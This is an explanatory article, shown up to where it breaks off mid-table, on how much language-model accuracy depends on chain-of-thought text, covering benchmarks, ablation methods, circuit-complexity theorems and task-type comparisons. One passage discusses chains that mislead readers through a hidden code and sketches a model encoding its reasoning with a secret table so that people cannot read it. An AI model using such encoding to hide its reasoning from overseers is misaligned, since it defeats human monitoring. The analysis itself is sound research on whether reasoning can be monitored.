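# How much accuracy depends on chain-of-thought text, and whether the gain survives paraphrase or encoding

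## What is compared, and how the loss is measured

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Models get many mathematics and science questions right more often when they write one first. To learn how much of this advantage depends on the text, researchers delete it, replace it with dots, shuffle it, have another model reword it, or ask the model to write it in a code, and then count how many answers are still correct. Small differences in procedure between these experiments can change the result by tens of percentage points.

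### Models and their written reasoning

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. For each new token, the network makes one forward pass, in which it runs the text so far through a fixed number of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer can draw on every earlier position in the text. A longer text gives a transformer more positions to process side by side, but no more layers. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Ceiling of a Task*, depth can grow only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input.

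*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the technique its name and opens with an example that compares two prompts on the same model. Both prompts begin with a solved problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. One gives only the answer, 11, while the other first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With the first prompt, the model answers 27. With the second, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gives the correct answer, 9.

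Developers can also train a model to write a chain of thought. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it is more likely to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, is a model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In the simplest scheme, the reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't favour chains that people can follow.

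Chains are much longer now than in the early experiments. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a chat model whose chains averaged four sentences. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a sample chain for one competition problem is about thirty lines long and states the answer, 70, seven times.

### The benchmarks

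A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the percentage that a model gets right. Most of the evidence on chain-of-thought text comes from six benchmarks.

GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. People wrote the problems for *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which estimates that fewer than 2% contain serious errors, so even a perfect solver might be marked wrong on a few.

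The MATH problems are harder. They come from high-school competitions and cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). The answer may be a fraction, a matrix or an algebraic expression, and a program has to find it in the model's output and recognise equivalent forms. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports differences of up to 5% in MATH accuracy between scoring programs with different extraction rules, so a gap of three points between two papers may come from the scoring alone. MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 problems from the MATH test set, which *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) held back for evaluation when it moved the other 4,500 into training.

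AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong school students. The Mathematical Association of America holds a main and an alternate sitting, each with 15 questions and a three-hour limit. The AIME 2025 benchmark has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues had each model write ten separate chains of thought for every problem to reduce random variation in the results.

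The remaining three are multiple-choice tests. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In its original form, the model writes nothing, and the scorer takes whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability right after the question. ARC-Challenge, introduced in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), contains science questions for grades 3 to 9 that two simple programs both got wrong, one based on text search and the other on how often words occur together. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its 198 questions were selected from a set of 448 because both expert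 annotators answered them correctly and most skilled non-experts got them wrong. The often-quoted expert score of 65% is for the full 448, not the Diamond subset.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Form of the answer | Accuracy from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | integer | close to 0% |
| MATH (MATH-500) | 5,000 (500) | number or expression | close to 0% |
| AIME | 15 per sitting | integer from 0 to 999 | 0.1% |
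| MMLU | 14,079 | one of four options | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | one of three to five options, usually four | about 25% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | one of four options | 25% |

The guessing level in the last column affects how a score should be read. Suppose a model gets 40% on a four-option test. If it knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.40, so k is 0.20. On AIME, guessing adds almost nothing. But the guessing level is a poor estimate of how well a model does without reasoning text. Lanham and colleagues tested a model that scored 68% on MMLU when it answered immediately.

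### The conditions

Answer-only accuracy is the score when the model must answer immediately, with no reasoning text. An ordinary chat model will usually do this if the prompt shows it answers without reasoning. A reasoning model often starts reasoning in the space meant for the answer, so researchers use a forced answer, in which they write the opening words, such as "Thus, the answer is", and the model completes the rest. Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.1 the AIME 2025 problems with no chain of thought. It scored 46.33% when it could write freely and 0% when it had to complete the forced opening. With its full chain, it scored about 88% under both procedures. The chain therefore appears to add 42 points under the free procedure and 89 under the forced one. Only the forced procedure measures answer-only accuracy, because under the free one the model can write a new chain.

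The score with the original chain intact is the upper reference point. Every other condition changes the chain in some way.

In removal experiments, the model finishes its chain of thought, and researchers then delete it or replace it with text that does not depend on its content. The term "erasing", as He and colleagues use it, covers all such replacements, whether the substitute is filler text, random tokens or a restatement of the question. An empty replacement is nearly the same as an answer-only test. Filler gives the network more positions to compute over without adding information about the problem. Any odd-looking substitute, such as a long run of dots, may lower accuracy simply because it is unlike anything in the model's training. Lanham and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for the slight drops they saw with long filler.

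Other experiments alter the chain after the model has finished it. Researchers shuffle its lines, blank out its digits or reword it, then force the model to answer. A finished chain usually states the answer, as the sample with seven 70s does, so a model that can still find the 70 among shuffled lines will score well. High accuracy here means that the answer is still readable in the altered text, but it is weak evidence that the model could have solved the problem by reasoning in that altered form.

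Altering the chain while the model is still writing it tests the reasoning more directly. Lanham and colleagues cut each chain off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on. A language model that could not see the question paraphrased the part they had kept, and the original model then finished the chain and answered. They did not paraphrase whole chains because the last steps almost always contain the answer, which a paraphrase would preserve. One weakness of their method is that the original model writes the rest of the chain in its usual wording and can restate there whatever the paraphrase lost.

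Finally, researchers can train a model on altered chains so that the altered form is familiar to it. If accuracy still falls after ample training, unfamiliar text is much less likely to be the cause. If accuracy holds, either the new form may carry the reasoning, or the model may have learned to do more of the computation inside its forward passes. The most extreme alteration is to train with no steps at all. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give GSM8K answers directly, its accuracy was 5.2%, against 20.6% for the same model trained to write full solutions.

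Training on chains and writing them at test time can also have opposite effects on accuracy. In the 2021 MATH experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on worked solutions raised accuracy by about 10% in relative terms over training on questions and answers alone. But their models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering than when they answered immediately. The models were weak, with accuracies below 7%, but the two effects need to be measured separately in strong models too.

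### Reasoning gain and retained share

Two quantities put the conditions on a common scale. The reasoning gain, in percentage points, is what the chain adds:

reasoning gain = accuracy with the chain − answer-only accuracy

The retained share is the part of that gain left after someone alters the chain:

retained share = (accuracy with the altered chain − answer-only accuracy) ÷ reasoning gain

In an invented example, a model scores 20% when it answers immediately, 90% with its chain of thought, and 83% after another model has rewritten the chain. The reasoning gain is 90 − 20 = 70 points. The rewritten chain keeps 83 − 20 = 63 of those points, so the retained share is 63/70, or 90%.

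If the model instead scores 70% when it answers at once, and the other figures stay the same, the chain adds only 20 points. Rewriting the chain still lowers accuracy by 7 points, from 90% to 83%, but the retained share of the gain falls to 13/20, or 65%. A reader given only "90% before, 83% after" cannot tell these cases apart, so an altered-chain result is hard to interpret without an answer-only score.

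The share has a serious defect of its own: it divides by the gain, and gains are sometimes tiny. If the gain is 70 points, an error of one point in the altered score moves the share by 1.4 points. If the gain is 2 points, the same error moves it by 50. More generally, let each of the three accuracies have an independent standard error s, and write R for the share and G for the gain. To a first approximation, the standard error of the share is

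s × √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²) ÷ G

For s, take 2.9 points, the upper bound that Chen and colleagues give for their 300 AIME runs per condition. With a share of 90% and a gain of 70 points, the standard error is about 6 points. With the same share and a gain of 5 points it is about 78, and the number is useless. (Using the same questions in every condition cancels some of this error. On the other hand, 300 runs on 30 problems are less informative about new problems than 300 different problems would be.)

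Small gains are common on tests that a model already handles well. Lanham and colleagues found that the chain added 0.77 points on the easy half of ARC, where the model scored 96% without it, and 1.02 points on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil-service examination. One point of noise would shift the retained share of the gain by about 130 percentage points on ARC and 98 on LogiQA.

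On HellaSwag, a text-completion test, the chain lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%. The retained share is meaningless in such a case. An altered chain that lowered accuracy further, to 61%, would have a retained share of (61 − 71)/(66 − 71), or 200%. The share is worth reporting only when the gain is positive and several times larger than the error, and even then only alongside the raw accuracies.

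### Needing the text and reporting truthfully

Accuracy experiments test whether a model needs the chain-of-thought text to reach the answer. Whether the text is faithful is a separate question. Lanham and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

A model's accuracy can depend on a chain of thought that misleads readers. If the wording carried a hidden code, deleting the chain would ruin the answers, yet a person who read it at face value would misunderstand how the model reached them. The mathematical results of He and colleagues allow for this, because they concern how much accuracy depends on the chain's content and hold whether or not the chain is faithful or readable. A chain can also be faithful but unnecessary. A model that can add two small numbers in a single forward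 pass may write out exactly the sum it performed, and deleting that text would not lower its accuracy. The loss of accuracy after deletion therefore doesn't show whether a chain is faithful.

A chain can also change a model's answers without improving them much. Lanham and colleagues found that cutting the chain short changed the model's answers more on LogiQA than on any other task except AQuA, a set of algebra problems, so the model was plainly using what it had written. Yet the whole chain raised accuracy on LogiQA by only about one point, which means nearly as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

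## What theory says a model can do without writing its steps

A model may fail without its chain of thought because nobody has trained it to answer directly. For some problems, it is possible to prove mathematically whether such training could ever succeed. The proofs compare a transformer with a logic circuit, and they all start from the fact that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers.

### Why written tokens add depth

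Each layer of a transformer computes a list of numbers for every position in the text. For position 50, layer 7 uses only what layer 6 produced for positions 1 to 50. Suppose layer 20 computes 3 × 17 = 51. Layers 21 and above can use the result, but layers 1 to 20 can't, even at later positions. A model with 32 layers can therefore do at most 32 layers of computation in sequence between reading the question and choosing the next token.

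If the model writes an intermediate result such as "51", layer 1 can start from that token in the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero. With T written tokens, the longest run of dependent steps is roughly T times what one pass allows.

### Circuits that can count

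A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that take in zeros and ones and output a zero or a one. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth is also the time the circuit needs if all gates work in parallel.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The gates can count, so one might test whether at most three of its inputs are 1. Given 110011, it outputs 0 because four of the inputs are 1.

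Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one forward pass of a fixed-depth transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰. They assume that each internal value has a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to point to any position in the text. Li and colleagues studied a more restricted transformer, which uses a constant number of bits and rounds after every addition. It can only solve problems in a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits can't count, so on long enough inputs it can't tell whether the number of ones is odd or even.

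The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that nearly all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that state-space models such as Mamba have the same limit.

TC⁰ still contains a lot. Its circuits can multiply and divide long numbers and sort lists, all in constant depth.

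### A long sum and a shell game

Suppose the task is to add a thousand numbers between 0 and 59 and give the remainder after division by 60. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so a circuit can count in parallel how often each number occurs and then combine the 60 counts. A circuit for a million numbers would need more gates but no more depth.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a "shell game" puzzle in which five cups in a row go through a long list of swaps. The result depends on the order of the swaps. If three of the cups stand in the order A, B, C, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives B, C, A, while the same swaps in the opposite order give C, A, B. Counting how often each swap occurs is therefore not enough to work out where the cups end up.

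In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that combining a long list of rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. If constant-depth counting circuits, which define the class TC⁰, could solve this problem for lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The impossibility results below for rearrangements all assume that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

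Some problems in which order matters are easier. Rearrangements of four objects don't commute either, but TC⁰ circuits can combine any number of them because their group (the set of rearrangements together with the rule for combining them) breaks down into a few commutative parts that a circuit can handle in turn. Mathematicians call such groups solvable, and the group of all rearrangements of five objects is not one of them.

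Instead of applying the swaps one at a time, a circuit can combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at once, then combine the results in pairs until one is left. Eight swaps take 3 rounds, 1,024 take 10, and a million take about 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but for a long enough list it exceeds any fixed number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can solve problems of this kind at any length n if it repeats a block of layers about log₂ n times. By their calculation, 32 ordinary layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers for 440,000, so a large model has enough layers to follow a list of a few dozen moves without writing anything. The result guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

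### How many written steps are needed

Li and colleagues proved that a constant-depth transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, each the output of one gate. For each token, the model reads the gate's two input values from the question or from earlier tokens, computes the result and writes it down for later gates to use.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the benefit of a chain of thought depends on its length in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. If the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the chain adds little, and they found no concrete problem where it would help. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, including the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly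 the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Li and colleagues explain why a very short chain adds little. A chain of 20 yes-or-no tokens has about a million possible versions. A shallow circuit can check every version in parallel and keep the one in which each token is what the model would have written. This works as long as the number of versions grows no faster than a power of the input length, as it does for chains of logarithmic length, but for chains as long as the input, it grows exponentially.

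They also trained small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. The models solved the task well with a chain, but without one their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5. A chain also provides more training signal, so in another condition they gave the model the running results as training targets but did not let it write them at test time. This didn't solve the rearrangements, but it worked well for shallow transformers on addition modulo 7, as long as the inputs were not too long.

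### The ceiling of a task

Results of this kind show that some transformer with a chain can solve a problem. He and colleagues consider any transformer that someone has already trained, and ask how well it can do without the content of its chain. Their answer uses the ceiling of a task, the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach. For a question x of length n with correct answer y(x), it is

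ceiling = the largest value of Pr[C(x) = y(x)] over all circuits C with depth at most d and at most nˢ gates

where d and s are constants and C may use random bits. The limits on depth and size are essential, because at any single length a large enough circuit could simply store every answer. The ceiling also covers a model that runs several times, provided that the number of runs doesn't grow with the input. Five passes, each reading the output of the last, amount to five shallow circuits stacked on top of each other, and the stack still has constant depth.

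He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit gets every input right. The ceiling may still be close to 100%, because the failures may be rare.
- It is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 100% by some fixed margin on all long inputs.
- It is maximally serial if the ceiling is no better than guessing, apart from a negligible term.

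Their main example is A5, the group of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. The task is to combine a list of these rearrangements into one, so guessing succeeds 1 time in 60. The task is maximally serial when the lists are random. It is only inherently serial if almost every list contains at most three moves that change anything, because a circuit can pick those out and combine them. S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements, lies in between. A circuit can count the odd moves to tell whether the result is odd or even, which rules out half the candidates, so its accuracy is at most 1/60, twice the chance level of 1/120.

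Three theorems follow, and they hold for every transformer, however developers trained it. The Necessity theorem is about erasing the chain:

accuracy with the chain erased ≤ ceiling

After the erasure, a constant-depth procedure makes the substitute text from the question, and the model runs one pass over the result, or a few more if the answer has several tokens. Nothing remains from the passes that wrote the original chain, so the whole computation is a shallow circuit. The model's accuracy therefore can't exceed the ceiling for shallow circuits, and it must fall by at least the original accuracy minus that ceiling.

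The Depth theorem concerns imitations. Let a shallow circuit write chains that resemble the model's, and let η be the average distance between the two sets of chains. It is 0 if both produce the same chains with the same probabilities, and 1 if no chain could come from both. Then

accuracy with the model's own chain − ceiling ≤ η

If a model gets 90% on a task with a ceiling of 1/60, every shallow imitation of its chains is off by at least 0.88. The proof has the model answer from the imitation instead of its own chain, which changes its accuracy by at most the imitation's error, η. Because the imitation doesn't depend on the model's chain, using it counts as erasing the chain, and by the Necessity theorem the new accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. A chain that lifts a model above the ceiling must therefore contain tokens that build on earlier tokens over a number of rounds that grows with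 the input.

The Locality theorem covers edits that keep some of the chain:

accuracy after the edit ≤ best accuracy of a shallow circuit that reads the question and the edited chain

The proof takes one line, because the model's last pass is itself such a circuit. If accuracy survives an edit, the answer must have been easy to compute from the text that remained. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. He and colleagues construct two transformers that write identical chains and always answer correctly. When the chains are shuffled, one still scores 100% and the other falls almost to chance because it fails to use information that is still there.

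### Tests on A5

To test the theorems, He and colleagues trained small transformers with two, four or eight layers to combine random lists of A5 elements. When the models wrote a chain giving the running result after each element, their accuracy was 1.000 at every length up to 128. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 0.015 and 0.019, where chance is 0.017.

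After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the models still depended on the written chain of thought. On lists of 32 elements, they scored 0.709 to 0.804 with the chain and 0.014 to 0.019 without it.

The drop fits the Necessity theorem, but it is weak evidence that A5 is special. The same models also fell to chance on the modulo-60 addition task, which a shallow circuit can solve perfectly. They had learned to take the answer from the chain and had no other way to get it.

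Models that never wrote a chain provide a better test. He and colleagues trained these with the correct running result as a target at every position, so the models had the same information during training. On A5, accuracy collapsed at length 16 with two layers and at length 64 with four, but was still 0.886 at length 64 with eight. The two-, four- and eight-layer models kept track of about the first 8, 30 and 110 elements, so models with more layers failed at longer lengths. On addition modulo 60, four layers were still enough at length 128.

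He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write only every second running result, or every fourth, and so on. All of these models stayed at chance, and only those that wrote every result succeeded. The theorems don't predict this failure. A chain half as long as the input still grows with the input, and combining two elements in one pass takes very little depth, so the failure must come from training.

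They also put the A5 problem into words for four open-weight Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt names an object's starting orientation, such as "Upright-North", lists the rotations, and gives a table of what each rotation does. The model has to name the final orientation. When it wrote a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B, the largest model, scored 62% on lists of four rotations, 29% on eight and 4% on sixteen. With filler or no chain, no model exceeded 3% at any list length. The researchers limited chains to 2,048 tokens, which may account for part of the decline on longer lists.

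| Task | Chance | Ceiling | Small transformers without a chain, length 128 | Qwen3-32B, four moves: full chain | Qwen3-32B, four moves: filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| A4 × Z5 (solvable, order matters) | 1/60 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| S5 | 1/120 | 1/60 | about 1/60 | not tested | not tested |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | about 1/60 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

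The Qwen3 results agree with the theorems, but the theorems don't explain them, because pairwise grouping combines four rotations in only two rounds and these models have dozens of layers. Filler also lowered accuracy just as much on the two tasks with a ceiling of 1. He and colleagues had expected almost no drop there and report that they were wrong. Qwen3 seems to work through all of these problems one move at a time, even when a shortcut exists.

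### What training can move inside the network

For some tasks, a model can learn to do the work internally instead of writing out steps, which Deng et al. called implicit chain of thought. In a 2023 paper, they trained a model to answer directly by having it learn from a model that writes its steps, a method known as distillation. In 2024, they started with a model that wrote its steps and gradually removed the steps during further training. He et al. point out that the finished model still answers in one pass, so the ceiling applies to it too.

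Below the ceiling, much depends on the training targets. Small transformers trained only on final answers stayed at chance on all four groups, even when adding just eight numbers modulo 60. They solved that addition when trained on the running results. On S5, a model trained only on final answers didn't learn even whether the result was an odd or even permutation after 120,000 training steps. Written steps can thus be useful in training even if the model never writes them at test time, which is the idea behind Deng and colleagues' method.

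Training may also fail to reach the accuracy the network is capable of. On A4 × Z5, the models without chain-of-thought text computed the commutative part of the answer almost perfectly but guessed among the four remaining candidates, so their accuracy was 25%, although 100% was possible.

Other designs add depth without adding text. A model can feed a list of numbers back into itself instead of a token, or run the same block of layers repeatedly. Research by He and colleagues shows that a constant number of such rounds does not raise the limit on what the model can compute. If the number of rounds grows with the input, they can do the same work as a written chain of thought. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a construction in which repeated layers replace some written tokens, but does not claim that all intermediate tokens can be removed.

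Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure of how much a network can do without writing its steps. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable intermediate step, and calculate upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses a related measure and finds that, in open-weight models, it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

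### How far a chain can shrink

The Depth theorem implies that, on a serial task, no training method can compress the chain to a fixed number of tokens for inputs of every length and keep accuracy above the ceiling. The same is true of a fixed number of unwritten rounds.

The theorem allows for cutting text that a shallow circuit could have produced from the question and the rest of the chain. He and colleagues prove that such text, which includes restatements of the question and repetitions of an answer the chain has already reached, adds nothing to the bound. In their view, developers could keep shortening a chain until only the steps that depend on earlier steps remain, and further cuts would lower accuracy on those inputs to the ceiling.

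Nobody knows exactly how long the remainder has to be. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper shows that for problems like the five cups, the number of written steps must grow faster than the logarithm of the input length. He and colleagues conjecture that A5 needs at least on the order of n/log n steps. For a list of 1,024 elements, log₂ n is 10, so the conjecture would still allow far fewer steps than one per element. Both statements leave out a constant factor, so neither gives a minimum token count for a particular question.

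### From growing inputs to real benchmarks

TC⁰ describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) note that a transformer might easily solve a problem outside TC⁰ when the input is short, so the theory doesn't rule out a transformer doing all the steps of a GSM8K problem in one pass.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, shows how large the gap can be. The paper starts from a 2024 theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, which needs no unproved assumption. An L-layer transformer fails at applying L functions in sequence once the prompt length n satisfies

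H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d is the size of each head and p is the number of bits per value. For Qwen-2.5-7B, with 28 layers and H × d × p = 57,344, the theorem guarantees failure only for prompts longer than about 10^(10^34) tokens. Benchmark prompts have a few hundred to a few thousand.

Real benchmarks also have unknown ceilings. Kurtulush assigned five benchmarks to complexity classes by judgement, such as GSM8K to a highly serial class and MMLU to TC⁰. A second language model then classified 964 individual questions. Agreement was 0.293 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well below the study's target of 0.7. Kurtulush concludes that real benchmarks mix several kinds of problem. He and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 52 to 82 points when they erased the chains of open-weight models on MATH-500 and AIME. Nobody can say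 how much of that loss better training could recover without knowing the ceiling.

The theorems also apply to chains that people cannot read. Suppose a small transformer learned to write its running A5 results with the 60 names swapped according to a fixed secret table. In each pass it could decode the last result, combine it with the next move and encode the new one, because a lookup in a 60-entry table takes only constant depth. It would depend on its chain as much as before. This differs from recoding or paraphrasing the chain of a model that has never trained on the new form. He et al. point out that if the rewriting preserves all the information, a drop in accuracy reflects only how well that model reads the new version.

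## Benchmark comparisons of answer-only and reasoned answers

Researchers measure the gain from reasoning by running the same benchmark questions with and without a chain of thought. Published comparisons consistently show a large gain in mathematics. Results for other subjects differ more between studies, partly because the studies use different methods to stop the model from reasoning and to extract its answers.

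### The first comparisons

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to answer without writing out the steps scored 5.2% on GSM8K, compared with 20.6% when it was fine-tuned to write them out. Because they fine-tuned the model separately for each condition, it was trained on the form of answer it had to give. Most later studies change only the prompt, so a model trained mostly to write out its steps may do badly without them simply because it has had little training in answering directly.

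Some of the 15-point gap may come from a calculator used at test time. The training solutions marked every calculation, and the calculator filled in the result whenever the model began a marked calculation. A model that writes only the final answer never begins one, so it gets no help from the calculator.

A year later, Wei and colleagues got large gains from prompting alone. They wrote eight worked examples by hand, put them before each question, and tested five families of models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters. The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when they answered directly. Gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. On GSM8K, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT-3 model and the largest version of Google's PaLM. On problems that take a single step, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy very little or lowered it.

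The researchers also read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer. The reasoning was sound in 48, and the other two reached the answer by coincidence. Of 50 chains with wrong answers, 23 were almost correct, with an arithmetic slip or one missing step.

Models no longer need 100 billion parameters to benefit from chain-of-thought reasoning. In Kurtulush's 2026 experiments, it raised the GSM8K score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by 60 points. Smaller models probably benefit now because developers train chat models to follow instructions and write out solutions.

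### Gains by type of task

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and then ran their own experiments to test whether a chain of thought helps with almost any question that takes some thinking, as many researchers assumed by then.

"To CoT or Not to CoT?" compiles 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers, which were found by searching 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. The chain raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other kinds of task, average accuracy was 56.8% with the chain and 56.1% without it. Even this small difference may overstate the benefit, because writing a chain takes much more computation than answering directly. A fairer comparison would give the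 direct method the same amount of computation, for instance by combining its answers to several prompts.

Some tasks outside mathematics and logic showed large gains, but several of them involved calculation. In one, the model reads a list of movements and has to keep count of the steps. Another, from the ethics part of MMLU, combines two independent questions, and the model has to choose the right pair of answers.

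In their own experiments, Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models on 20 datasets with two prompts, one instructing the model to think step by step and the other to answer immediately. With the second prompt, the answer started on average within about the first 60 characters of the output, so the models were answering without writing out steps.

| Type of task | Examples | Answer-only accuracy (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) | Reasoning gain (points) |
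|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH, GPQA | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | logic problems, BIG-Bench Hard | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, ARC | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | law-school admission questions, murder mysteries | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | everyday situations | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The mathematics average covers four datasets, including GPQA. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28% on GPQA in both conditions, which is about chance, so the chain of thought had no measurable effect there. Without GPQA, the average gain in mathematics is about 37 points. The GPQA scores can't show whether reasoning helps with graduate-level science, because these models could not answer the questions with or without it, at least under this procedure.

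Stronger models gained less on GSM8K because they could already answer more of the problems directly. Chain-of-thought raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 18.5% to 85.4%, a gain of 67 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 62.2% to 96.1%, a gain of 34. On a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, Claude's answer-only accuracy fell to 32.3%. Evidently, it could do much of the arithmetic without writing it down when the numbers were small.

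Chain-of-thought text helps mainly on mathematics, but it sometimes helps elsewhere. Sprague and colleagues tested 182 combinations of model and dataset in the knowledge, soft-reasoning and commonsense groups, with a strict correction for the number of tests. Chain-of-thought significantly improved accuracy in 59 of them. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU Pro, where the gains came mostly from calculation. Many of the others were on datasets with questions designed to take several steps. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 87.6% on a set of murder mysteries in which the solver must match each suspect with a motive, a means and an opportunity.

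### The equals sign

MMLU covers so many subjects that an overall gain of a few points could come from any of them. Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of the questions and the chains to predict where the chain would help. This led them to find that checking only for an equals sign in the question or the model's response worked just as well.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o mini's MMLU score by 5.2 points. The 10.5% of questions with an equals sign contributed 3.5 of those points. The gain was about 33 points on these questions and about 2 points on the rest.

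The paper says that "as much as 95%" of the MMLU gain comes from such questions. Later work, such as Kurtulush, often quotes the figure without the qualification. The share varied from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%. The extremes are not very informative, because most of these models gained only 2 to 6 points in total. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had a share of 94% but a total gain of 1.9 points.

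MMLU Pro gives steadier figures because it involves more calculation and the gains are larger. Chain of thought added 17.7 points for GPT-4o, of which 17.1 came from questions with an equals sign. Across the 14 models, these questions accounted for 51% to 98% of the gain. The pattern also holds in subjects that don't sound mathematical. Business was among the three subjects that benefited most for both Llama models the researchers examined, because the answers to many of its questions are sums of money.

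Because the equals sign may appear only in the model's chain of thought, the method sorts questions partly by how the model tried to solve them. It therefore can't always predict whether a question will benefit from chain of thought.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

Solving a word problem means setting up a calculation and then carrying it out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly says that this is 20% too many. The solver has to see that the true number is 48 ÷ 1.2, and then work out that this is 40. Sprague and colleagues wanted to know which of these steps chain of thought helps with.

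The models wrote the plan as a short Python program. In one condition, the model then had to give the answer immediately. In another, it worked through the program step by step in writing. In a third, a computer ran the program. The table shows percent accuracy for two of the models on GSM8K and on the version with larger numbers.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | GPT-4o mini, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B, larger numbers | GPT-4o mini, larger numbers |
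|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 39.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 12.3 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2 | 39.3 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7 | 92.0 | 49.7 | 51.5 |
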